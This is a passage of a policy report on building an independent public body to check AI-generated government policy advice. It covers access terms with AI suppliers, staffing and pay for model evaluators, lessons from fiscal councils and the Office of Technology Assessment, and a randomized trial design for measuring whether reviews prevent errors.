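| The assessor can disclose the effect of redactions | Anthropic and METR; OpenAI and Transluce | Yes, and it should insist on this |
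| The company can request a delay | OpenAI and its assessors | Only for a short, fixed period, for example to fix a security flaw |
| No published results on internal-only models | OpenAI and Transluce | Yes, unless the government uses the model |
| The company approves the assessor's staff | OpenAI and Transluce | No, the state can run its own security checks |
| The company decides on further access | OpenAI and Transluce | No, the law or a contract should define it |

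A body checking policy advice would rarely need to publish the kind of research secrets that Anthropic redacted. In the housing example, the prompts and outputs behind the 80% claim rate would mostly be in the ministry's records. If the supplier refused to let the body publish the system's error rate on old costings, the body should decline to certify any claim that depends on that rate.

A public body also has a bargaining advantage that METR lacks, because the government is a customer. The legislature could ban ministries from using a model for policy advice unless its supplier gives the scrutiny body access to every version the ministries use. A supplier that withdrew access would lose the ministries' business. Some suppliers might refuse these terms, and ministries would have to do without their models. Setting the condition in law would be safer than relying on each ministry's contract,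 since a minister who disliked the body could drop the condition from the next contract.

### Using tools from the companies it checks

The body may also use AI tools from the same companies to find errors. A supplier could raise the price, change the model or close the account. Depending on the contract, it might also see the body's questions and learn which flaws the reviewers look for. Even an honest supplier could disrupt a review by withdrawing an old model halfway through.

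If the body can't issue an urgent verdict without one company's tool, that company could stop it from publishing. The body should therefore have a second AI supplier and at least one model that it runs on its own computers, even if it is less capable. It should save important calculations as code that works without any AI system. Once a year, it could switch off its main tool for a week and measure how many reviews it completes and how many planted errors its staff find.

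### Who could stop publication tomorrow?

A designer could start by comparing the proposed law with the OECD principles one by one. The OECD (2025) did this for a bill on Northern Ireland's fiscal council and noticed, for instance, that the bill would have the Department of Finance make appointments without specifying merit as the basis. This method would have missed Canada's gap, though, because the principles don't cover vacancies.

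A second check is to imagine that the body will publish a damaging finding tomorrow, such as that the housing ministry has no evidence for its claim rate. For each safeguard, the designer asks who could stop publication and how.

| Safeguard | Who could stop publication, and how | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The cabinet, by leaving the post empty when a term expires | Legal powers that belong to the office, and a deputy who takes over automatically |
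| Removal | A majority in one chamber, by passing a resolution | Removal only for listed causes, with the consent of both chambers |
| Budget | Whoever releases the money, by withholding payment for staff or computing | Funding for several years, with each year's money paid in advance |
| Access to information | The ministry, by calling the advice a cabinet confidence, or the supplier, by closing an account | Access rights in law, and a right to publish that the body couldn't assess the advice |
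| Freedom to publish | The supplier, by demanding redactions or a delay | A deadline after which the body can publish without the supplier's agreement |
| External evaluation | The government, by suspending the body's work during a review | Reviews on a fixed schedule that leave its powers intact |

The designer should repeat the exercise for the day after a head's term ends, since Canada's office would have passed on most other days.

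This check finds only sudden threats. A compliant head might publish every report on time but soften the verdicts for seven years. A legislature can also abolish the body, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment. The OECD considers full transparency the best protection for independence, and transparency should help particularly against a compliant head. If the body publishes its data and methods, outsiders can redo its estimates and notice when they start to favour the government.

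## Hiring and keeping people who can do the checking

Legal safeguards can protect a scrutiny body's verdicts, but the body also needs people who can reach them. Some of its staff must know how to test AI models, and AI companies pay such people far more than governments usually do.

### The skills and the size of a minimal team

The work needs policy analysts, model evaluators, auditors, statisticians and lawyers. Model evaluation is the newest of these fields. In a job advertisement titled *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, Anthropic seeks people who can both design experiments and build the software to run them, and lists psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, as a useful background. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, points out that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it failed because of a flawed test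 question.

To estimate the size of a minimal team, suppose the body reviews 60 major proposals a year and each employee has 40 weeks for this work after leave and training. The workloads below are invented, but a designer could replace them with figures from a pilot.

| Skill | Task in the housing example | Weeks per proposal | Other weeks per year | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy analysis | Judge the 80% claim rate and the effect on rents | 5 | None | 8 |
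| Model evaluation | Ask the AI system the same question in many forms | 2 | 40, testing new model versions | 4 |
| Audit | Trace the $2 billion back to prompts and code | 2 | None | 3 |
| Statistics | Work out how uncertain the saving is | 1 | 20, planting errors and scoring old forecasts | 2 |
| Law | Get access to benefit records and the supplier's logs | 0.5 | None | 2 |

The legal work would fill less than one post, but if the body had only one lawyer, a resignation could leave it unable to enforce its right to information. The body would have 19 specialists in total. The Institute for Progress assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which adds about three people. With a head, the body would employ 23.

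The institute puts the full cost of a US technical post at about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200. It adds 10% for other overheads, then another 18% for contractors and computing. On those assumptions, the body would cost about $10.4 million a year. The institute applies the same salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical staff.

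CBO published about four cost estimates per employee in 2024, along with its other work. This body would complete fewer than three reviews per employee, which seems reasonable because it would also have to test AI systems. The number of staff it needs depends most on the number of proposals. With 120 proposals a year, it would need 34 specialists.

### What the posts pay

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Its US counterpart is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both compete with AI companies for evaluators, though neither checks policy advice. The table compares pay in two government job advertisements, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* (2026) and NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* (December 2025), with pay in two from Anthropic, the one for evaluators and *Research Engineer / Scientist,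 Alignment Science*. The comparison is rough because the advertisements date from different times.

| Employer | Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, London | Research scientist or engineer | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Anthropic, London | AI safety researcher | £260,000–£370,000 |
| NIST, Washington or San Francisco | AI research scientist | $120,579–$195,200 |
| Anthropic, San Francisco or New York | Model evaluation engineer | $300,000–$405,000, plus shares |

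Anthropic's lowest London salary is 1.8 times the British institute's highest. In the US, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the salary cap for most government employees, and senior researchers at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

But only four of the 23 posts are for model evaluators. Paying them the middle of Anthropic's US range, instead of $195,200, would add about $630,000 a year in salaries, or 6% of the body's budget. The harder problem is fairness, because an evaluator would then earn far more than an experienced economist in the same office. Giving all 19 specialists the same rise would cost about $3 million a year.

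The British institute pays a technical allowance on top of the ordinary civil service salary. At the highest advertised level, the salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute contributes 28.97% of the salary to the employee's pension but nothing on the allowance. A new body could pay evaluators a similar allowance without rewriting its whole pay scale.

### How governments recruit specialists

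Slow hiring can lose candidates whom the pay would have attracted. The AI Security Institute told the Civil Service Commission, Britain's civil service regulator, that people in its field expect to start work about a week after applying. The law allows exceptions to open competition when the civil service needs them, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*. The commission let the institute hire small numbers of people for specified kinds of role without seeking approval for each one. In return, the institute had to hold technical and behavioural interviews and report on its hiring. The commission has since extended the arrangement to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

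Fast hiring matters more when people don't stay long. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that some of the institute's roughly 100 employees call their time there a "tour of duty". If evaluators stay two years and each replacement takes six months, a fifth of the evaluation posts will be vacant at any time, compared with 4% if each replacement takes one month.

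Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving for family reasons about two years after he started. One departure is weak evidence about turnover, but his account of the job in *Reflections on AISI* helps explain why people accept lower pay. He had left Google DeepMind expecting to give up most of his research to advise on policy. He came to think that safety teams at AI companies follow a fairly narrow range of approaches, which leaves plenty of valuable research for outsiders. The institute also offers early access to new models and opportunities to publish. A body that checks policy advice could offer similar freedom, though it would depend on suppliers for early access.

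Many of the institute's staff turned down pay packages worth millions, according to The New York Times. That shows some excellent people will work for less, but not how many refused the institute's offers because of the pay.

The US centre has had more trouble. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements among the ways to join. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has lost staff, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Institute for Progress estimates that it needs $26 million for a minimal version of its work and $84 million for all of it. Higher salaries alone probably wouldn't solve the staffing problem, because researchers who want to publish have little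 reason to join an office that has stopped publishing.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a research centre that a private organisation would run for the Department of Commerce under a long-term contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Such a centre can pay more than the civil service and let its staff publish. But recent ones took about 18 months to set up, and the federation acknowledges concerns that agencies have renewed contracts without properly assessing the alternatives. The sponsoring agency would also still need its own specialists to judge the centre's work. Even a small centre might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, which is too much for a 23-person body but could make sense if several scrutiny bodies shared it.

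### What Congress lost with the Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. Committee leaders requested its studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. According to Washington Monthly, the office brought in academics and company researchers as temporary staff and co-authors. After one of its reports questioned the accuracy of lie detectors, Congress banned most private employers from using them.

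In the mid-1980s the office also concluded that President Reagan's missile defence programme had only a remote chance of working, which many Republicans resented. A decade later, Republicans won both chambers of Congress after promising to shrink government, and they cut off the office's funding. The office cost only $22 million a year, but closing it let them say they had eliminated an entire agency. It had worked mainly for senior committee members, so few other members defended it.

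Frank Lucas, who was in Congress at the time, recalled in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020) that many of his fellow Republicans also thought the office duplicated other sources of advice and had become biased. Its studies could take 18 months, which was too long for many bills. A new body could avoid some of these problems by answering short questions from ordinary members, but its staff will sometimes have to tell a powerful politician that a favourite project won't work.

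In 2019 GAO, the US audit office, created a science and technology team to take over much of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* reports that the team grew from 49 people to 129 by 2022. Washington Monthly later put it at 150, about the size of the old office in 1994. The team writes long assessments and two-page briefings that legislators can use in debates. In 2021 it examined a planned system that would use machine learning to detect biological attacks, and warned that it could raise more false alarms. Homeland security officials agreed and withdrew the plan.

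The team has not replaced the board of legislators or the outside co-authors, and Washington Monthly found no sign that it planned true peer review. Its early work on semiconductors offered more than 70 policy options, but it came late in the drafting of a 2022 law and relied on experts it didn't name. The team's director thought the work probably had little influence. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of the old office, worries that GAO's audit culture leaves less room for studies of what Congress may face in future. But that culture is an advantage for checking AI policy advice, because most of the work is finding out whether a specific claim is true or a specific system works as claimed.

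GAO has since lost almost 200 employees after fights over its funding and a wave of retirements, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*. More than 120 accepted early retirement or a buyout in the first round of offers, and about 45 applied in the next. The acting head, Orice Williams Brown, told legislators that the losses had hit the information technology group particularly hard. This group appears to run GAO's own computer systems rather than audit other agencies' technology, but losing such people would still hurt a body that has to run models on its own computers and protect suppliers' secrets.

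GAO's budget request for 2027 would pay for 10.2% fewer staff than the agency had at the end of fiscal year 2024, and Brown warned that GAO might take longer to start new work. An office that shrinks by inviting people to leave has limited control over which skills it loses. The 23-person body could lose half of its evaluators if two people resigned.

### Secondees and contractors

A secondee works for the public body while still employed by another organisation. This gives the body skills it couldn't otherwise afford, but the secondee may expect to return to a company with an interest in the verdict. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* describes an unusual case in which the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, hired the civil servant who led the British government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back to the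 same job. openDemocracy calls this a potential loophole in the rules that stop former officials from lobbying their old colleagues.

The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Ben Buchanan, who joined the Biden White House this way, told the Washington Examiner (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*) that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. Fellowships that place technologists in Congress also draw criticism because some have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar, quoted by Transformer, considers the fellowships broadly positive but asks why Congress doesn't hire these people directly.

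Direct hiring doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Matt Clifford, who designed the UK's AI strategy, later took a job at Anthropic and resigned as chair of a public research agency after a legislator objected, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The US government was stricter about past employment. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials made Collin Burns resign as director of the US centre after the White House realised he had once worked for Anthropic.

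Many of the best evaluators have worked for AI companies. Rather than exclude them, the body could require staff to sell their shares in suppliers and bar them from reviewing a former employer's systems for two years. It should accept secondees from universities, but not from companies whose models it checks. A small team would also have to avoid hiring too many people from one company. If three of its four evaluators had recently left the housing ministry's supplier, only one could review the ministry's system. Rules about where staff can work next are harder to set, because a long ban on joining a supplier protects the body's verdicts but puts off applicants. The body could pay departing evaluators for six months while the ban applies.

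Contractors are useful for short projects, such as building software to test a model with the same question in a hundred forms. But according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a UK government letter, departments may be unable to recruit permanent digital staff even when they have the money, and may keep relying on temporary workers instead. When a contractor leaves, the scoring body may still have the software, but its staff may no longer know why the tests work as they do. The body should own the code and notes, and withhold the final payment until an employee has run the tests without help. It should also ask whether the contractor works for any of the suppliers.

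### What AI tools change

AI tools can take over some of this work, but someone has to test them. Suppose the tools cut the time per proposal from five weeks to three for policy analysts, from two weeks to one for auditors, and from two weeks to one and a half for evaluators, while testing adds 40 weeks of work a year for the evaluators and 20 for the statisticians. The body would then need 17 specialists instead of 19, with three fewer policy analysts and one fewer auditor, but one more evaluator and one more statistician. If ministries also used AI to increase the number of proposals from 60 to 90, the body would need 22.

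These figures are also invented, but they show why AI tools might not solve the hiring problem. The tools could reduce the need for people who are fairly easy to find and increase the need for evaluators, who are the hardest to hire.

Within each profession, searching documents and writing routine code would matter less. Skill at questioning officials in person would matter more, and so would judging assumptions, since the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee found its tools weakest there. An analyst who has studied housing benefits for ten years may notice that an assumed 80% claim rate comes from a country where families don't have to apply.

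Analysts usually develop that judgement by doing the routine work that the tools would take over. If the body stopped hiring junior staff, in ten years it might have nobody to replace its senior analysts. It could have junior analysts redo a random sample of the tools' work by hand, which would train the analysts and measure how often the tools are wrong.

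## Testing whether scrutiny bodies improve policy

Even an independent, well-staffed scrutiny body can change nothing, because ministers may ignore it. The closest evidence on whether such bodies work comes from fiscal councils. Many countries have one, and economists can compare these countries' forecasts, deficits and debts.

The effect of a fiscal council is hard to measure. A government that has already decided to control its deficit may create a council as part of the same effort, and its finances would probably have improved anyway. Eichengreen and Gupta raise the possibility in *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions* that a council's apparent effect only reflects discipline policymakers already had. Other countries created councils during a debt crisis because EU law required it, and their forecasts may have improved because the crisis ended. Councils also differ a lot.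 Some estimate the cost of new policies, but many are too small for that and only comment on the government's figures. Very few have any power over taxes or spending, so nearly everything they achieve depends on someone else's decision.

Researchers have looked for effects of fiscal councils on the accuracy of official forecasts, on compliance with fiscal rules (legal limits on deficits, spending or debt), and on deficits and debt. An effect should be easiest to find in forecasts, which many councils assess directly, and hardest to find in debt, which also depends on recessions and elections.

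### Forecast accuracy

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, compared official forecasts with results in 27 EU countries. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit every country in the same year. The typical error in forecasts of the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments) was smaller by 1.13% of GDP when a country had a fiscal council, a difference equal to about two-thirds of the average error in the whole sample.

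The estimate is large but statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. Growth forecasts showed no clear improvement in accuracy. Beetsma and colleagues also tested whether forecasts became less optimistic, and found no significant change for either growth or the budget in their main calculations. So one of the four main tests was significant at the 10% level. If councils had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant 34% of the time. The paper's conclusion that councils seem to eliminate optimistic biases in budget forecasts is stronger than these results support.

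A newer study, *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), provides better evidence. It followed 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Countries introduced their institutions in different years, so the study could separate the effect of an institution from changes that affected every country. The researchers found smaller errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending, and describe the reductions as statistically and economically meaningful. Growth forecasts improved within two years, while revenue and spending forecasts took four to five.

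If governments that had already become more careful created the councils, and the councils themselves had no effect, budget forecasts should have improved at about the time the councils started. The delay fits better with officials gradually learning that someone will check their work every year. It could also reflect a slow recovery in countries that created councils during the debt crisis, if the comparison countries recovered at a different speed.

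The two studies disagree about growth forecasts. The newer one is probably more reliable because it covers twice as many countries and a few more years. Half of the councils created after 2007 began work after 2013, so Beetsma and colleagues could observe them only briefly.

Budget forecasts depend on growth forecasts. *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?* (Beetsma, Busse and colleagues, 2022) found that errors in growth forecasts were the most important explanation for errors in EU budget forecasts. When GDP in current prices grew one percentage point faster than forecast, revenue grew about 0.7 points faster than forecast and spending about 0.4 points faster. It is therefore a little odd that the 2018 study found more accurate budget forecasts without more accurate growth forecasts.

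The 2022 study also found that the average error in EU budget forecasts was close to zero. Greece's forecasts were too optimistic by 2% of GDP on average, and Luxembourg's were too pessimistic by 1.75%. A council can reduce optimism only where forecasts are too optimistic, so an average over all countries may hide a large effect in the few with that problem.

### Rules, deficits and debt

Beetsma and colleagues measured compliance by how far each country's budget was from the limit in its fiscal rule. For spending and budget-balance rules, compliance was better by 1.06% of GDP when a country had a council, a difference again significant only at the 10% level. They found no improvement for debt rules, which they attribute to debt changing slowly and being exposed to large shocks. Their measure counts a legally permitted suspension of a rule as a breach, which they think makes councils look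 less effective than they are.

They suggest that councils improve compliance largely through better forecasts, because the effect was no longer significant after controlling for errors in budget forecasts. That is plausible, but an effect that is barely significant at a lenient threshold can lose significance for many reasons, including a smaller sample.

The spread of councils has not ended rule-breaking. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, counted 54 councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010, but still found widespread and persistent departures from deficit and debt limits. According to the IMF, about 60% of advanced economies broke their debt rules between 2014 and 2019, and 20% broke their deficit limits. Among emerging and developing economies, 40% broke each kind. This shows that a country can have a council and still exceed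 its limits for years. It doesn't prove that councils fail, since fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have one, and those that do might have broken their rules more often without it.

Marcano, Sánchez and Puente (2024), in *¿Los consejos fiscales inciden en la gestión de las finanzas públicas nacionales?*, measured the effect of fiscal councils on deficits and debt. For each country with a council, they built a "synthetic" country, a weighted average of countries without councils that had followed almost the same path before the council was created. They compared the two over the next five years. In the simplest calculation, councils improved the primary balance by 1.9% of GDP. This effect was no longer significant when they adjusted for differences such as income and inflation, and they found no significant effect on the overall balance or on debt.

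The table gives the main estimates from the two studies, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Study | Estimated effect of a council, % of GDP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of error in primary balance forecasts | Beetsma and colleagues | −1.13 | −2.31 to +0.05 |
| Size of error in growth forecasts (percentage points) | Beetsma and colleagues | +0.25 | −0.60 to +1.10 |
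| Distance from the limit in spending and balance rules | Beetsma and colleagues | +1.06 | −0.02 to +2.14 |
| Primary balance | Marcano and colleagues | +1.92 | +0.17 to +3.68 |
| Overall budget balance | Marcano and colleagues | +1.44 | −0.30 to +3.17 |
| Government debt | Marcano and colleagues | −4.20 | −19.4 to +11.0 |

The data behind the last row are compatible with councils reducing debt by 19% of GDP, which would be a major success, or increasing it by 11%. Only 13 countries had enough data for this calculation, which is too few to settle the question. People who say that councils have no effect on debt are often referring to this result.

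### How a council might have an effect

The usual explanation is reputation. If a council tells voters that a forecast is unrealistic, a finance minister who publishes it anyway loses political standing. The 2022 study partly supports this. Budgets turned out better relative to plans in countries with councils, mainly where a council with a high media profile produced or assessed the economic forecast. But the comparison didn't control for lasting differences between countries, so the result may arise because councils get more attention where voters already care about deficits.

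A council also breaks the government's near-monopoly on detailed budget forecasts. Banks and international organisations publish their own growth forecasts, so a government looks foolish if its own is far from theirs, but few outsiders can forecast a budget in as much detail as the government. Beetsma and colleagues think this may explain why they found that councils had a stronger effect on budget forecasts than on growth forecasts.

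Strict fiscal rules may make this check more necessary. In the same study, countries with stronger rules published more optimistic budget forecasts, perhaps because a favorable forecast lets a government appear to comply. A legislature that made approval of a policy depend on its AI-generated forecast would create a similar temptation to make the forecast optimistic.

It is less clear which features of a council matter. Eichengreen and Gupta cite studies in which councils improved budgets only if they were sufficiently independent, or improved them more after gaining experience. Beetsma and colleagues compared councils by legal independence, protected budgets and age, but couldn't identify any feature that made a difference. There are sound reasons to protect a new body's independence, but nobody yet knows how much each safeguard improves its results.

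Outside forecasters can also absorb the bias they are supposed to correct. In *Fiscal forecast errors*, Merola and Pérez (2013) compared budget forecasts by 15 European governments with those by the European Commission and the OECD for 1999 to 2007. Both the governments' and the outside forecasters' errors varied with the timing of elections.

Merola and Pérez explain this with a simple model. An outside forecaster's error has an unavoidable technical part, a part that comes from lacking the government's inside information, and a political part copied from the government's forecast. By staying close to the official forecast, the outsider picks up inside information, such as planned tax changes, but also some of the political bias. Suppose a government understates next year's deficit by 1% of GDP before an election. A forecaster that gives 60% weight to the official figure and 40% to its own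 unbiased figure will understate the deficit by 0.6% of GDP.

The Commission and the OECD still did better than the governments. In a 2014 summary, also called *Fiscal Forecast Errors*, Merola and Pérez report that both were more independent, especially in economic upturns. They suggest that national councils might do better still, because they could get more inside information, and that the threat of penalties for poor forecasts might reduce the bias at its source.

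A body checking the housing proposal would face the same choice over the ministry's 80% claim rate. It could match the ministry's estimate just by accepting that rate, so agreement with the ministry is a bad measure of the body's success.

### What carries over to AI advice

Judging by these studies, official forecasts will probably improve if outsiders check them every year, but the effect on policy is much less certain. The same should hold to some extent when an AI system produces the forecasts, because the minister who publishes them still has a reputation to lose.

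Reputation works slowly, though. Revenue and spending forecasts took four to five years to improve, and a ministry might replace its AI model several times in that period. So the body should publish each ministry's record across all the models it has used, so that changing models doesn't reset the record.

Publicity may also work less well on AI errors than on political ones. It can push an official to stop biasing a forecast, but if an AI system overestimates a claim rate because the research it relied on is wrong, publicity won't correct the research. However, a supplier could use published errors to improve its next model within months, faster than any finance ministry can retrain its economists.

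The biggest gap in this evidence is about capability. Councils and finance ministries employ economists with similar training, and both learn within a year or two how far off a budget forecast was. We can't infer from the councils' record whether reviewers would improve advice from a system that is better at the work than they are, or advice whose results nobody can observe.

### A trial for a new body

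Marcano and colleagues point out that nobody can randomly assign fiscal councils to countries. But a body that reviews AI policy advice could randomly choose which recommendations to review, because a ministry that uses AI may produce hundreds of them a year.

Each ministry would register a final draft of each recommendation before learning whether the body would review it. An office independent of both would then randomly select half of a group of similar recommendations, such as those from one ministry with similar costs, for the body to review in its usual way. The rest would go through the ministry's own checks. Proposals as large as the housing transfer should stay outside the trial, since few legislators would leave the review of a $20 billion-a-year programme to chance. The trial would therefore provide little evidence about the most important cases.

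The main outcome could be whether the minister adopts a recommendation that contains a serious error. The trial plan would have to define a serious error, for example as one that reverses the main claim or changes its main figure by more than 20%. A separate panel would judge the registered drafts and the adopted versions from both groups without knowing which ones the body had reviewed. The panel should have more time than the reviewers and use different AI tools, or it may miss the same errors they did.

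The body could get a perfect score on this outcome by deterring ministers from adopting anything, so the trial should also count the sound recommendations that ministers drop and the weeks of delay. Forecast errors after one year are worth recording but would be a poor main outcome, because a review may change which policies ministers adopt and therefore which forecasts anyone can check. Cameron (2022), in *How can independent fiscal institutions make the most of assessing past economic forecasts?*, also warns of conceptual and practical problems in judging forecasters by their past errors.

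The organisers should publish the outcomes they will measure, the sample size and the method of analysis before the first draw. They should count every recommendation in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if the review came too late to matter. Otherwise the body could make its results look better by leaving out its failures.

If *p*₁ is the share of recommendations adopted with a serious error when there is no review, and *p*₂ the share when there is one, each group needs about this many recommendations:

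7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The table applies the formula to invented cases in which the body completes 60 reviews a year, like the 23-person body in the staffing example.

| Assumption | Serious errors without review | With review | Recommendations per group | Years needed |
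|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 70%, and ministers act on every finding | 10% | 3% | 191 | 3 |
| Reviewers catch 70%, and ministers act on half | 10% | 6.5% | 967 | 16 |
| Reviewers catch 20%, and ministers act on every finding | 10% | 8% | 3,211 | 54 |
| Reviewers catch 70%, ministers act on half, and the trial covers only risky recommendations | 30% | 19.5% | 262 | 4 |

A trial of all recommendations would be practical only if the reviewers were good and ministers nearly always listened. A trial of only risky recommendations, such as untried policies with large claimed savings, would be feasible under less generous assumptions. Because reviews are the scarce resource, the organisers could also leave two recommendations unreviewed for every one reviewed. In the last row, that would cut reviews from 262 to 187, but the panel would have more documents to judge.

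The panel will make mistakes too. If it noticed only 80% of serious errors in both groups, the trial in the last row would need 350 recommendations per group instead of 262. Four years is also a long time when suppliers replace their models often. Random assignment would keep the comparison fair because both groups would get new models at the same time, but the result might describe models that nobody used any more. Four similar bodies running the same trial could finish in just over a year.

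Comparing reviewed with unreviewed recommendations would underestimate the body's effect, because the body may improve the unreviewed ones too. Officials who know that a review is possible may take more care with every draft, and may apply what they learn from one review to the next recommendation. To measure these effects, the organisers could randomly assign whole policy teams to a high or low chance of review and compare their first drafts. That takes a larger sample, because drafts by one team tend to share errors. If each team wrote 20 drafts whose errors had a correlation of 0.05, each group would need about 510 recommendations from 26 teams, instead of the 262 recommendations needed otherwise.

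A third group that gets only one critique from an AI system, with no human reviewer, would also be useful. If that prevented nearly as many errors as the full review, the legislature could save most of the money.

The results would let a legislature compare the body's cost with its benefits. In the last row of the table, 60 reviews a year would prevent about six serious errors. The 23-person body would cost an estimated $10.4 million a year, or about $1.7 million per error prevented. The legislature should decide before the trial what result would justify keeping the body, because afterwards the ministries it criticised and the body's own staff will have reasons to argue for different thresholds.
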